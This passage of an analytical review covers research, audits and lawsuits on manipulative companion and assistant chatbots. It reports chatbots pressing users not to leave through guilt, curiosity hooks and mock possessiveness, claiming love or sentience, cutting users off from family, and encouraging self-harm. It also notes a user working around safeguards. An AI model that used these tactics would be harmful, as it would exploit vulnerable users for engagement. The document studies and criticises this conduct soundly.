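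After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then put a small tag under each reply that used a tactic, identifying the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users could open the reply to see the flagged phrase, an explanation of how it might affect them, and the hidden aim it might serve. A summary counted the tactics used across the conversation.

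People without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, while people with it moved 3.3 points, 78% less. People with DISARM also had less trust in the chatbot's good intentions (3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0). The two groups differed less in whether they planned to act on its advice, so some people apparently distrusted the chatbot but still meant to do what it suggested.

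Users with DISARM also seldom confronted the chatbot. In 40.5% of their messages, they continued the conversation without objecting. They disputed the content of the advice in 28.4% and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. The more often people went along, the further they tended to move towards the chatbot's aim, though this may be because people who were harder to persuade argued more.

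The 78% reduction depended on information that ordinary users don't have. Before each reply, the manipulative chatbot recorded which tactic and aim it would use, and DISARM displayed that record. An employer that had secretly ordered guilt messages would be unlikely to show Ana such a record. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, a language model's labels barely agreed with those of two human readers (kappa between 0.010 and 0.106), and the two readers agreed with each other only moderately (0.352 to 0.486).

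The experiment is therefore good evidence that accurate disclosure can protect people, but nobody yet has a reliable way to produce it against a deployer's wishes. Such disclosure also improves on the explanation button in Benke's prototype by revealing whom the influence serves as well as what prompted it.

People may also be reluctant to admit that a chatbot persuaded them when researchers have just warned them that it is manipulative, so part of the reduction could reflect what they were willing to report. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether mistaken labels would turn people against an honest one. That matters because false alarms would be common if most chatbots were honest, just as they are for rare emotions.

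### How far laboratory results carry over

Four of the five papers found that a chatbot with a hidden aim can change what people say they believe or prefer after one conversation. Zhan and colleagues, who didn't measure beliefs, found that such a chatbot can get people to disclose more about themselves. All five papers provide much less evidence about how often chatbots influence people in these ways outside the laboratory or how much harm this does, and their limitations could make the effects seem either larger or smaller than they are.

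Some features of these experiments probably exaggerate the chatbots' influence. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, participants made choices for an imaginary person, so bad choices had no consequences for them. Smith and colleagues steered people towards topics on which they had weak, uncertain opinions, and used beliefs that had shifted most in the earlier study. Participants in the DeepMind studies couldn't leave the browser window to check a claim. Real users can search the web, ask a friend or take time to decide.

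Real costs also seemed to weaken the effect in the policy studies, where the chatbots reversed many more opinions than the cards did but did not significantly increase donations. In the finance studies, however, people who had talked to a chatbot were more willing to stake their bonus. That bonus was about a dollar, so it is hard to say how they would treat their savings.

Other features of the experiments probably led them to underestimate how much chatbots can influence people. Each experiment took place in a single session, with a chatbot that participants had no reason to care about. A companion chatbot may have months of conversations to draw on. A workplace chatbot has the employer's authority behind it, but no participant had a job at stake. Researchers also set a minimum length for most of the conversations, so they couldn't properly test chatbots' attempts to stop people leaving.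 Others have studied these attempts in companion apps' replies to goodbyes.

It is unknown whether the effects last, because participants gave their final ratings immediately after the conversation. A belief that fades by the next morning does little harm unless the person has already bought something or revealed a secret.

The way participants were recruited also limits these findings. Most were paid volunteers from online platforms who were used to surveys, and many used AI regularly. This may make them more alert to manipulation than an average user, or more willing to accept a chatbot's advice. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental illnesses to protect them from distress, which was the right decision but removed some of the people who are easiest to exploit.

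That choice reflects an ethical limit. Researchers may not ruin someone's finances or deepen their depression to find out whether a chatbot could. Akbulut and colleagues therefore used small, harmless changes as substitutes for harmful outcomes, and Shen and colleagues avoided topics such as self-harm. The safeguards also have side effects. After Smith and colleagues told participants about the deception, their trust in AI assistants in general was lower than before the study, including among those who had used DISARM.

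The experiments also provide little evidence about the specific danger of reading emotions. The chatbots could respond to feelings that people expressed, and some had personality scores, but none of the researchers compared a chatbot that tracked a person's moods with an otherwise identical one that didn't. They also didn't test a manipulative chatbot in a work team. It is still unclear whether knowing that Ana is anxious would make her employer's messages more effective, and by how much.

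## Audits and chat records of chatbots in public use

In the laboratory experiments, researchers wrote the instructions that made chatbots manipulate people. Researchers who study commercial chatbots usually can't see the instructions, so they audit a product by sending it standard messages and recording its replies, or they collect conversations that users have chosen to share.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

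*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited companion apps at the moment a user tries to leave. Most of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or paid extras, so they gain when people stay longer. When a user says goodbye, the software can detect that they are about to leave.

The researchers searched real conversations for phrases such as "gtg" and "ttyl" to find out how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. They found a farewell in 23.2% of conversations with the older chatbot Cleverbot, 11.5% of those with the wellness app Flourish, and 11.8% of those from an earlier experiment. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one, and more than half of the longest did. An app that responds manipulatively to goodbyes would therefore reach its most engaged users most often.

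The audit examined 200 replies each from PolyBuzz, Talkie, Character.ai, Chai, Replika and Flourish. GPT-4o simulated the users, though accounts of the study differ on whether they were real because its abstract describes "1,200 real farewells". In each conversation, GPT-4o chatted for four exchanges and then sent a farewell picked at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now". Each conversation began in a new account or a fresh chat, so the app couldn't draw on earlier ones.

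Two of the researchers labelled the replies and agreed on almost all of them. They found 374 manipulative replies, which used six tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"), in 34% of the manipulative replies;
- implying that the chatbot will suffer if the user goes ("Please don't leave, I need you!"), in 21%;
- pressing the user for an answer ("You're just going to leave?"), in 20%;
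- hinting at something the user will miss, such as a selfie the chatbot has just taken, in 16%;
- acting as if the user needs permission to go ("No, you're not going"), in 13%;
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye, in 3%.

PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59.0% of farewells, Talkie to 57.0%, Replika to 31.0%, Character.ai to 26.5%, Chai to 13.5% and Flourish to none. De Freitas and colleagues had included Flourish, which is owned by a public benefit corporation, because they expected it to behave differently.

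The results section gives an overall rate of 37.4%, the average of the five apps that used the tactics. Including Flourish lowers the rate to 31.2% (374 of 1,200). The abstract gives 43%, which doesn't follow from the published counts for either five or six apps. That figure matches the average of the four apps with the highest rates (43.4%), so it may be left over from a version of the analysis without Chai, but this is a guess.

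All three figures are percentages of farewells. If users said goodbye in 12% of conversations and the apps responded manipulatively to 37.4% of those farewells, the tactics would appear in about 4.5% of conversations. The audit also can't show how the apps treat someone who has used them for a year.

### Whether the replies kept people talking

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on people. Their abstract mentions four experiments, but only three had human participants, with a total of 3,458 people. In the first, 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then had to send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies from the audit, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

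The table shows what they did next. Its last column comes from the third experiment, in which 1,137 other people read a short exchange with an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something to miss | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
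| Acts as if the user needs permission | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Presses for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Implies the chatbot will suffer | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it sent nearly 16 times as many messages as the neutral group. The paper's figure of up to 14 times is the increase over the neutral group. The absolute effect was modest, with the average stay rising from 16 seconds to just over 90 seconds.

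The comparison also favours the manipulative replies because the neutral reply closed the conversation, while the most effective manipulative one practically required the user to ask "What is it?" No group received a non-manipulative reply that also invited an answer, such as an offer to save the user's notes. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of leaving a conversation open.

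Participants' ratings suggest that those who thought they might miss something stayed out of curiosity. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer. This would fit people telling the chatbot off and then leaving. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects. Participants gave these ratings afterwards, so the ratings are weaker evidence than the differences in behaviour.

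Some people also seem to have kept talking out of the politeness they would show a person, though they knew Jessie was software. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75.4% of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 42.8% they did so politely. One participant told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too". Others answered the message about grabbing their arm by offering to come back later.

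Guilt had no effect, which resembles the DeepMind result and has the same limitation, since participants had only just met the chatbot. In the second experiment, 1,160 people talked for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye, and the hint of something to miss worked equally well after either length of conversation. This tactic probably works without a relationship because it relies on curiosity. A plea not to be abandoned might work much better on someone who has confided in a companion every night for months, but no participant had done so.

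The third experiment shows how the tactics might harm a company. Possessive and needy replies made people much more inclined to stop using the app, to warn others about it and to think that its maker deserved to be sued. Hinting that people might miss something had no significant effect on any of these, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. Companies therefore have little commercial reason to give up this tactic, which works best, at least if people react to real apps as they did to an imaginary one.

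Real participants sometimes reacted more strongly. After the first experiment, one of them posted a screenshot of the farewell on Reddit, where others compared the chatbot to controlling former partners.

### Behaviour without a known motive

An audit records what a chatbot does, but the same behavior can have several causes. If a chatbot pleads with a user to stay, the company may have instructed it to discourage people from leaving. The company may also have rewarded long conversations in training without checking how the model prolonged them, or the model may have learned from fiction that lovers beg each other to stay.

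On some apps, a chatbot's words may not reflect the company's choices. Character.ai advertises millions of characters created by its users, and GPT-4o talked to randomly selected popular characters on Character.ai, PolyBuzz and Talkie. Someone who creates a jealous vampire presumably wants it to be possessive. The company still decides which characters to promote and whether they may ignore a goodbye, even if it didn't write what they say.

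De Freitas and colleagues write that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells, but they also list how the behaviour arises, and whether designers know about it, as open questions. Their evidence better supports leaving those questions open. How often the apps used the tactics also doesn't closely match how they made money. Chai carried advertising and sold extras, as PolyBuzz did, but used the tactics less than a quarter as often.

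Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay. This weakens any defence that such pressure is an unavoidable side effect of the technology, but it doesn't establish what the other companies intended. To establish that, an investigator would need the companies' instructions to the model, their internal messages, or the results of any tests they ran comparing different farewells. Auditors could find some evidence of intent by testing whether an app's behaviour changes with what the company stands to gain. If an app begged free users to stay but let subscribers leave, the difference would be less likely to be accidental.

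A company that never checks how its chatbot responds when users say goodbye is careless, even if nobody can prove it meant to manipulate them.

### Screenshots from Replika

Tests with simulated users can't show what happens to real people. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied conversations that Replika users had posted on the app's largest Reddit forum. They downloaded six years of posts, up to March 2023, and extracted the text from the screenshots, which gave them 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users.

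The researchers judged that 29.3% of the excerpts involved harmful behaviour by the chatbot, which they sorted into six categories: relational transgression, harassment, verbal abuse, self-harm, misinformation and privacy violations. They compare relational transgression with manipulation, sexual harassment and infidelity between people, and consider it the most neglected category. Earlier research on AI harms had mostly dealt with systems that make decisions or give information, which don't form relationships with users.

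Zhang and colleagues also classified the chatbot's role in each harm as perpetrator, instigator, facilitator or enabler, depending on whether it started the harmful behaviour and how directly it took part. The role matters for deciding who is responsible and how to fix the problem, because insulting someone without provocation is a different fault from going along with a user's plan to hurt himself.

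The 29.3% comes from screenshots that users chose to post, so it isn't the share of all Replika conversations that were harmful. People rarely post ordinary chats, and shame may keep them from posting some of the worst ones. The data also end before most of today's language models appeared. The study is good evidence of the kinds of harm that occur, but it can't support an estimate of how often they occur.

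### Chat logs from delusional spirals

Full chat logs reveal more than screenshots because they show how a relationship with a chatbot develops. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm or whose families reported it. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which user and chatbot together reinforce false beliefs. One user came to believe he had invented faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot compared him to Einstein.

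The researchers recruited some users through a survey, advertised publicly and by word of mouth, and others through a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Journalists referred a few whose stories they had covered. The researchers then excluded logs without signs of delusion. The sample therefore can't show how common such experiences are or how these logs compare with those of heavy users without such problems.

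Most of the conversations whose model is known were with GPT-4o in ChatGPT, a general assistant that OpenAI doesn't sell as a companion. The chatbots still expressed romantic or friendly affection to every user. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. One told a user, "I believe in you, with every ounce of my soul". On average, such claims appeared in 21.2% of a chatbot's messages.

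Some of these findings are more reliable than others. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers compared a sample of its labels with their own. The labels agreed closely on claims of sentience (kappa of 0.89) and romantic interest (0.90), but hardly at all on friendly affection (0.03). Each comparison covered only 20 messages. Romantic interest is therefore the better measure of affection here, and the chatbot expressed it at least five times in 14 of the 19 logs.

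After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. Conversations also continued more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at the same relative point in a conversation. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, but acknowledge that causation could run the other way. People who talk for hours have more time to become intimate, and those already in love with a chatbot have a reason to keep talking.

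Some of these cases began with ordinary requests. One user was writing a screenplay, grew attached to a character and asked the chatbot to play the part. After the chatbot produced love letters, the user fell in love with it. Another asked for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. A third checked the chatbot's claims against articles and the opinions of people they knew. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and told the user they were in danger for having discovered something others wanted to suppress. Casting doubt on the people around someone was one of the eight manipulative cues in the DeepMind experiments.

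Nobody appears to have ordered any of this, and users sometimes contributed to it. One user asked the chatbot for text that would preserve its personality despite OpenAI's safeguards, then pasted it into new conversations. The result still resembles emotional exploitation, though no one clearly set out to benefit. OpenAI gained long conversations, but AI companies often deny that time spent on their products is a goal.

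The chatbots also handled crises unreliably. The 19 users sent a total of 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, and one of the users died by suicide. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but they encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%. Only three users sent five or more such messages, so these percentages describe a few people in distress and not chatbot users in general.

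### Replaying the conversations to newer models

Companies often respond to such findings by saying that they have since replaced the model. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models behave differently, using excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 of the users' logs and models available by spring 2026. For each user message, the new model was given the original conversation up to that point and wrote one reply. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reply showed the behaviour in question.

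The table gives the share of replies that did so, for some of the models.

| Model | Claims or implies sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Claims to understand the user as nobody else does | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 21.1% | 0.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.3% | 31.1% | 6.9% | 47.4% |
| GPT-4o | 45.4% | 50.0% | 13.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 59.2% | 12.0% | 37.4% |
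| Grok 4.20 | 66.2% | 71.9% | 25.2% | 37.4% |
| Replies in the original logs | 81.1% | 90.8% | 50.6% | 28.0% |

The behaviour differs widely between companies, so it depends at least partly on their choices or effort. OpenAI's models improved a great deal between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, but not steadily. GPT-4o claimed sentience far more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo (18.1%). Larger models weren't reliably better either. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or claimed a special bond about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

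These rates don't describe ordinary use. The researchers picked excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so the last row was bound to be high. The excerpts also started each new model partway through a conversation that another chatbot had already led astray, which the new model might never have reached by itself. But GPT-4o behaved much better in the test than in the original logs, most of which it had written. Part of that gap comes from selecting the worst moments, but the test also left out ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and its hidden instructions, so a model with a low score may behave worse in the product people actually use.

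With 350 more messages of conversation history, the share of cases in which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. An audit that stops after four exchanges, as the farewell study did, would miss this kind of change, and so would a company that tests its chatbot only on single questions.

Role play explains some of the failures. Qwen3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as fiction. In one case it wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative, I am 'alive'". This distinction, though sensible for a novelist, doesn't protect a user who has stopped treating the story as fiction.

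### When support feels the same

Sentience claims and pleas to stay are visible in a transcript. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examined a subtler behaviour, agreeing with an upset person's account of who or what is to blame. The researchers took 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice and had GPT-5.6 reply to each three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

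Both roles made the replies more comforting, but the friend agreed more with the writer's explanation of events and offered fewer other ways of seeing them, while the therapist did the opposite. Two short sentences of instruction were enough to produce this difference, so any company that sets up its chatbot as a friend may get more agreement even without instructing it to agree.

Chi and colleagues found that people without clinical training caught only 60% of the replies that two clinically trained raters had both identified as endorsing the writer's view. The untrained participants also rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful. A company that judges its chatbot by customer ratings would therefore miss the problem.

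Agreement isn't always a fault, since the writer may be right about the boss or the boyfriend. Neither the chatbot nor the raters could determine this from the writer's side alone. The study also covered only first replies, so it didn't test the plausible suggestion that such agreement makes conflicts worse.

### How common emotional use is, and whether it helps

AI companies hold the records that could show how often such harms occur, but they have published only parts of them. According to the chat-log study by Moore and colleagues, Anthropic has estimated that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are emotional, such as requests for support, advice or companionship. OpenAI has published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of mental health problems, including suicidal intentions. Replika reported more than 40 million users in 2025.

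Surveys give much higher figures than Anthropic's. Moore and colleagues cite one in which 16% of US adults had used AI for companionship and another in which 24% had used chatbots for mental health. In a survey of US teenagers, 52% regularly used AI for companionship. Both sets of figures can be right because surveys count people and Anthropic counts conversations. A person who asks for comfort in one of fifty chats would count fully in a survey, but only 2% of their chats would count towards Anthropic's figure. Claude's users may also differ from those of companion apps.

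None of these numbers measures manipulation or harm. Psychiatrists' case notes come a little closer. Moore and colleagues report that researchers who searched a large collection of these notes found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have contributed to harm. That number is small, but it includes only people already receiving psychiatric care whose doctor recorded their chatbot use.

Companies also tend to use language models to count sensitive conversations. Moore and colleagues advise caution about the results because their own labelling tool made many errors. They want companies to give independent researchers anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases. Researchers could then compare people who came to harm with similar users who didn't, which isn't possible with 19 volunteered logs.

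There is also real evidence that chatbots can help people. De Freitas led earlier research in which AI companions reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. One of the studies involved daily 15-minute conversations for a week. In a randomised trial that Moore and colleagues describe, adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved significantly more with a therapy chatbot than people on a waiting list did. This shows only that the chatbot was better than no help, not that it matched a therapist, but many lonely or depressed people have no other help.

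The same app can easily both help and manipulate a user. A companion that eases someone's loneliness one day can make her feel guilty the next day for leaving, and the guilt is stronger because the companion has helped her. The benefit also makes users dependent on the company. De Freitas and colleagues note that some users reacted with something like grief when Replika removed its erotic role play.

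The research on loneliness doesn't suggest that people need to be pressured to keep chatting to feel better. Conversations in the week-long study had a fixed length, so there was no incentive to prolong them. A company that makes companion chatbots could test this by switching off manipulative farewells for a random half of its users and comparing the two groups' loneliness a few months later.

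## Lawsuits and regulators' findings

Lawsuits can uncover evidence that auditors can't get, because courts and state attorneys general can make a company hand over chat records and internal documents. So far, these lawsuits have produced many allegations and very few findings. As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a list of cases compiled for the app maker Veisund.

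### The families' suits against Character.AI

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired its two founders.

The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later suit, summarizes her allegations. Within a month or two of starting to use the app, Setzer had withdrawn from the people around him. He paid $9.99 a month for the premium version and had sexual conversations with characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*. One character encouraged him to be with it exclusively. He wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without it and felt he had fallen in love with it. He was exchanging messages with it just before he died.

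In September 2025, the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who also died by suicide, sued the company in Colorado. They allege that a character told her how much it loved her, and that she distanced herself from friends and family after she started using the app. Kentucky's complaint cites a *60 Minutes* report that she mentioned 55 times that she intended to end her life, and that the app never notified her parents.

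If these accounts are accurate, they describe emotional exploitation. A character that tells a child it loves them and asks for exclusivity gives the child a reason to keep coming back, and the company earned subscription fees from at least one of the two children. The accounts don't show that anyone at the company wanted its characters to behave this way.

Character Technologies argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech. On 20 May 2025, the judge in Garcia's case declined to accept this at that early stage and let most of her claims proceed. Moen counts this as the only substantive ruling in any of the cases on the list. The ruling did not establish what had happened to Setzer, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy.

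Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026 without a trial, Horwitz (2026) reports for Reuters in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. Moen says the settled cases were dismissed in October. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, counts five settlements in wrongful-death suits and says they establish "concrete legal liability". But a settlement isn't a verdict, and companies also settle to save money or avoid publicity. Mills's count of wrongful-death suits is also doubtful, because Kentucky's complaint lists five suits by families, and only Garcia's and the Peraltas' concern a child who died. The other three concern self-harm and sexualized conversations.

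### Kentucky's suit and the passages it unredacted

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January 2026. The state calls the app defective but makes no product liability claim. Two of its five counts, one over misleading claims about safety and one over the exploitation of children's data, rely on Kentucky's consumer protection law. The other three concern data protection, privacy and unjust enrichment.

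The count about children's data comes closer to the subject of emotion-aware chatbots than any other claim in these cases. Kentucky alleges that the company designed its characters to simulate friendship, empathy and trust, that children responded by disclosing private feelings, and that the company used those disclosures to train its model and earn subscription revenue. A court could uphold this count on the ground that the company never asked parents for permission, without deciding whether the simulated friendship was manipulative.

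Kentucky also tries to show what the founders knew. They had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google held back over safety concerns. One founder, Noam Shazeer, said in a 2023 interview that he wanted to build Character.AI and "launch as fast as we can". That same year he said it would be very helpful to people who were lonely or depressed. These remarks are better evidence of haste than of a plan to manipulate. But Klenk treats manipulation as careless influence, so carelessness about how the characters held people's attention might qualify.

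The public version of the complaint had blacked-out passages drawn from documents the company had given the state in confidence. On 7 October 2026, the attorney general filed an unredacted version. Horwitz reports that it describes conversations from 2025 in which one character insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and urged them to starve themselves, while another encouraged a user who was considering self-injury. In March 2025, a user complained to the company that a chatbot had mocked them as a mentally ill child and told them to kill themselves.

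Character.AI didn't immediately respond to Horwitz, though it has said it prioritizes safety. A Google spokesman said Google had no role in developing the products. Horwitz adds that it isn't clear how the conversations came about. Kentucky alleges that at least some of the users were children.

These passages are appalling and abusive, but they are weak evidence of manipulation because insulting users isn't an obvious way to keep them on the app. They do support Kentucky's claim that the company misled parents about safety, especially since the conversations took place after it announced new safeguards in October and December 2024. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour in October 2026 and couldn't. The app may have improved by then, but one reporter's test can't rule out rare failures.

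### The bankruptcy and the chat records

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, five days after Kentucky's unredacted filing. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself. The lawsuits seem to have been only one cause of the bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that attributes it to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and cites development costs.

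Law360 describes Disney's $20 million offer as the baseline bid in an auction of Character.ai's assets, whereas CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* describes it as payment for a non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property. The difference matters to users because such a licence would leave their chat records available for someone else to buy.

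Forty attorneys general raised this problem in a court notice on 14 October. The records include private conversations about mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The attorneys general also pointed out that the company's restrictions on minors are voluntary, so a buyer could reverse them.

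Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that one bidder has since proposed to pay $10 million for assets including the app and the records of users' conversations. That is about 50 cents for each of the 20 million monthly users in Kentucky's complaint. The deal depends on transferring the records, including what people confided in characters, without asking users again. Brinsa also cites a test, described in a bankruptcy filing, in which a character told a researcher posing as a 12-year-old, "no one can see us".

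Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits, but US law lets governments keep enforcing consumer protection rules. Governments can't easily collect money from a bankrupt company, so Kentucky's request for $2,000 per wilful violation may bring in little money. The state's request for an order that also binds the company's successors could matter more.

### The suits against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. Like Kentucky, Florida is suing an individual as well as a company, so it matters what that person knew and decided. Calvert (2026) argues in *Why Regulate Chatbots?* that, whether or not Florida wins, the suit probably gives other plaintiffs a "playbook" and shows lawmakers which features they might ban. Moen reports that other states brought suits on 14 October, but the claims in all these suits are still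 allegations.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's design. They allege that the company built GPT-4o to make users dependent on it by remembering intimate details, expressing human-like empathy, flattering them and being available at all hours. They also say that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his mother.

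In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had bypassed its safety measures in violation of the terms of use, and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used ChatGPT. Both accounts could be largely true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still encourage a user to rely on it instead of the people who could help.

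### Replika: a complaint and a fine

In January 2025, three organisations filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission about Luka, the company behind Replika. Mills reports that they accuse Luka of deceptive marketing, including fake testimonials, and of design choices that take advantage of vulnerable users. They consider the app's prompts to upgrade manipulation, not just hard selling. These prompts resemble the example of a chatbot that comforts a lonely customer and then mentions the premium subscription.

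Any organisation can send the Commission a complaint, and the Commission doesn't have to act on it. It is not known to have acted against Luka in response, so the complaint remains an accusation by campaigners.

Italy's data protection authority did reach a decision. It had ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023, and in May 2025 it announced a fine of €5 million. Mills gives three grounds:

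- Luka had no sufficient legal basis for processing users' data, including what they revealed about their feelings;
- it was not open enough about how it used the data, particularly data about minors;
- its age checks were inadequate.

None of these is a finding that Replika manipulated anyone. A companion app could comply with all three rules, by checking ages, publishing a clear privacy policy and asking for consent, and still manipulate its users. The decision is still relevant to exploitation, because proper age checks would keep out some of the users who are easiest to exploit, and a company with less emotional data has less to use against its users.

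### The design features the cases blame

The complaints blame much the same features, though they concern different products.

| Feature | Who alleges it | How it might exploit a user |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of love | Garcia and the Peralta family | The user stays to avoid hurting or losing the character |
| Discouraging other relationships or outside help | Garcia and the Raine family | Nobody else is close enough to notice a problem |
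| Claims to be a real person | Kentucky | The user trusts the character as a friend |
| Constant availability | The Raine family | Nothing interrupts a growing dependence |
| Memory of personal details | The Raine family | The chatbot knows what moves the user, who would have to start again elsewhere |
| Prompts to pay during intimate use | The complaint about Replika | The user buys in order to protect the relationship |

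Availability and memory also make these products useful. People value a crisis line that is open all night and a friend who remembers their troubles. Neither feature seems wrong unless it accompanies something else on the list. But it is hard to think of a good reason for a chatbot to tell a distressed child not to talk to his mother. If courts treated every item on the list as equally suspect, they would condemn much of what helps lonely people.

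### How well the defences hold up

Besides free speech, the companies rely on user choice, warnings, prior illness and the safeguards they added later.

User choice is a reasonable defence when an adult writes a jealous character and enjoys quarrelling with it. It is much weaker when the user is 13, and weaker still if the company recommended the character. A related defence is Section 230, a US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Kentucky argues that it doesn't apply because the company's own model wrote the replies. That seems right about the replies, but users wrote many of the descriptions that shape the characters.

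Character.AI displays a notice that its characters aren't real people, but Kentucky says the characters sometimes insist they are real. Even if the characters never contradicted the notice, it wouldn't stop users from becoming attached.

On the day Garcia sued, the company announced a notice after an hour of continuous use and a pop-up directing users to a suicide helpline. In March 2025, it began telling parents how long their children spent with each character, but not what they talked about, and a child could avoid this by changing an email address. In October 2025, it said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. Kentucky says children can still get in by entering a false birth date.

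US courts generally don't accept later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. These improvements don't excuse the earlier product either. They do suggest that a safer design was possible, which weakens any claim that the harm was unavoidable.

### Proving that a chatbot caused the harm

Prior illness is the hardest defence to assess. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Bipolar disorder can cause delusions by itself, so assessing the defence requires deciding what would have happened if he had never used ChatGPT.

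Statistics can't show whether a chatbot caused a particular person's psychiatric crisis. If heavy use of a companion chatbot raised the yearly risk of a crisis among isolated teenagers from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, it would cause one of every three crises among heavy users, and the other two would have happened anyway. Plaintiffs in US civil courts must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. On these figures alone, all three families would lose, even though the chatbot had caused one of the crises.

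In general, the share of cases due to the chatbot is (R − 1)/R, where R is the risk with the chatbot divided by the risk without it. This share is more than half only if the chatbot more than doubles the risk. Nobody has a reliable estimate of R for companion chatbots. The invented figures also show how a chatbot with millions of users could do a great deal of harm that almost no individual could prove.

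A chat log can provide better evidence about an individual case than such averages. It would be strong evidence of harm if a user had no thoughts of self-harm until the chatbot raised the idea, or cancelled a doctor's appointment because it told him to. But if the conversations and the user's despair grow darker together, the chatbot may be making him worse, or he may be turning to it more because he is getting worse. Setzer was diagnosed with anxiety and a mood disorder after he started using Character.AI. That timing is consistent with the app having harmed him, but it doesn't rule out an illness that was already developing.

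A user's existing illness doesn't automatically defeat a claim, because a long-standing rule of US injury law holds defendants responsible for the harm they cause even if a healthier person would have escaped it. A company whose records show that a user is fragile also has a weak argument that this fragility excuses it. But courts have often treated suicide as an independent act for which the defendant isn't responsible, with exceptions that vary by state. The families' settlements left these questions unanswered for chatbots.

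Consumer protection suits avoid part of the problem of proving causation. Kentucky can win on its claim that the company made misleading promises about safety without proving that a character caused a particular death. That claim is closer to one about process harm than outcome harm, although Kentucky's unfairness claims still refer to substantial injury.

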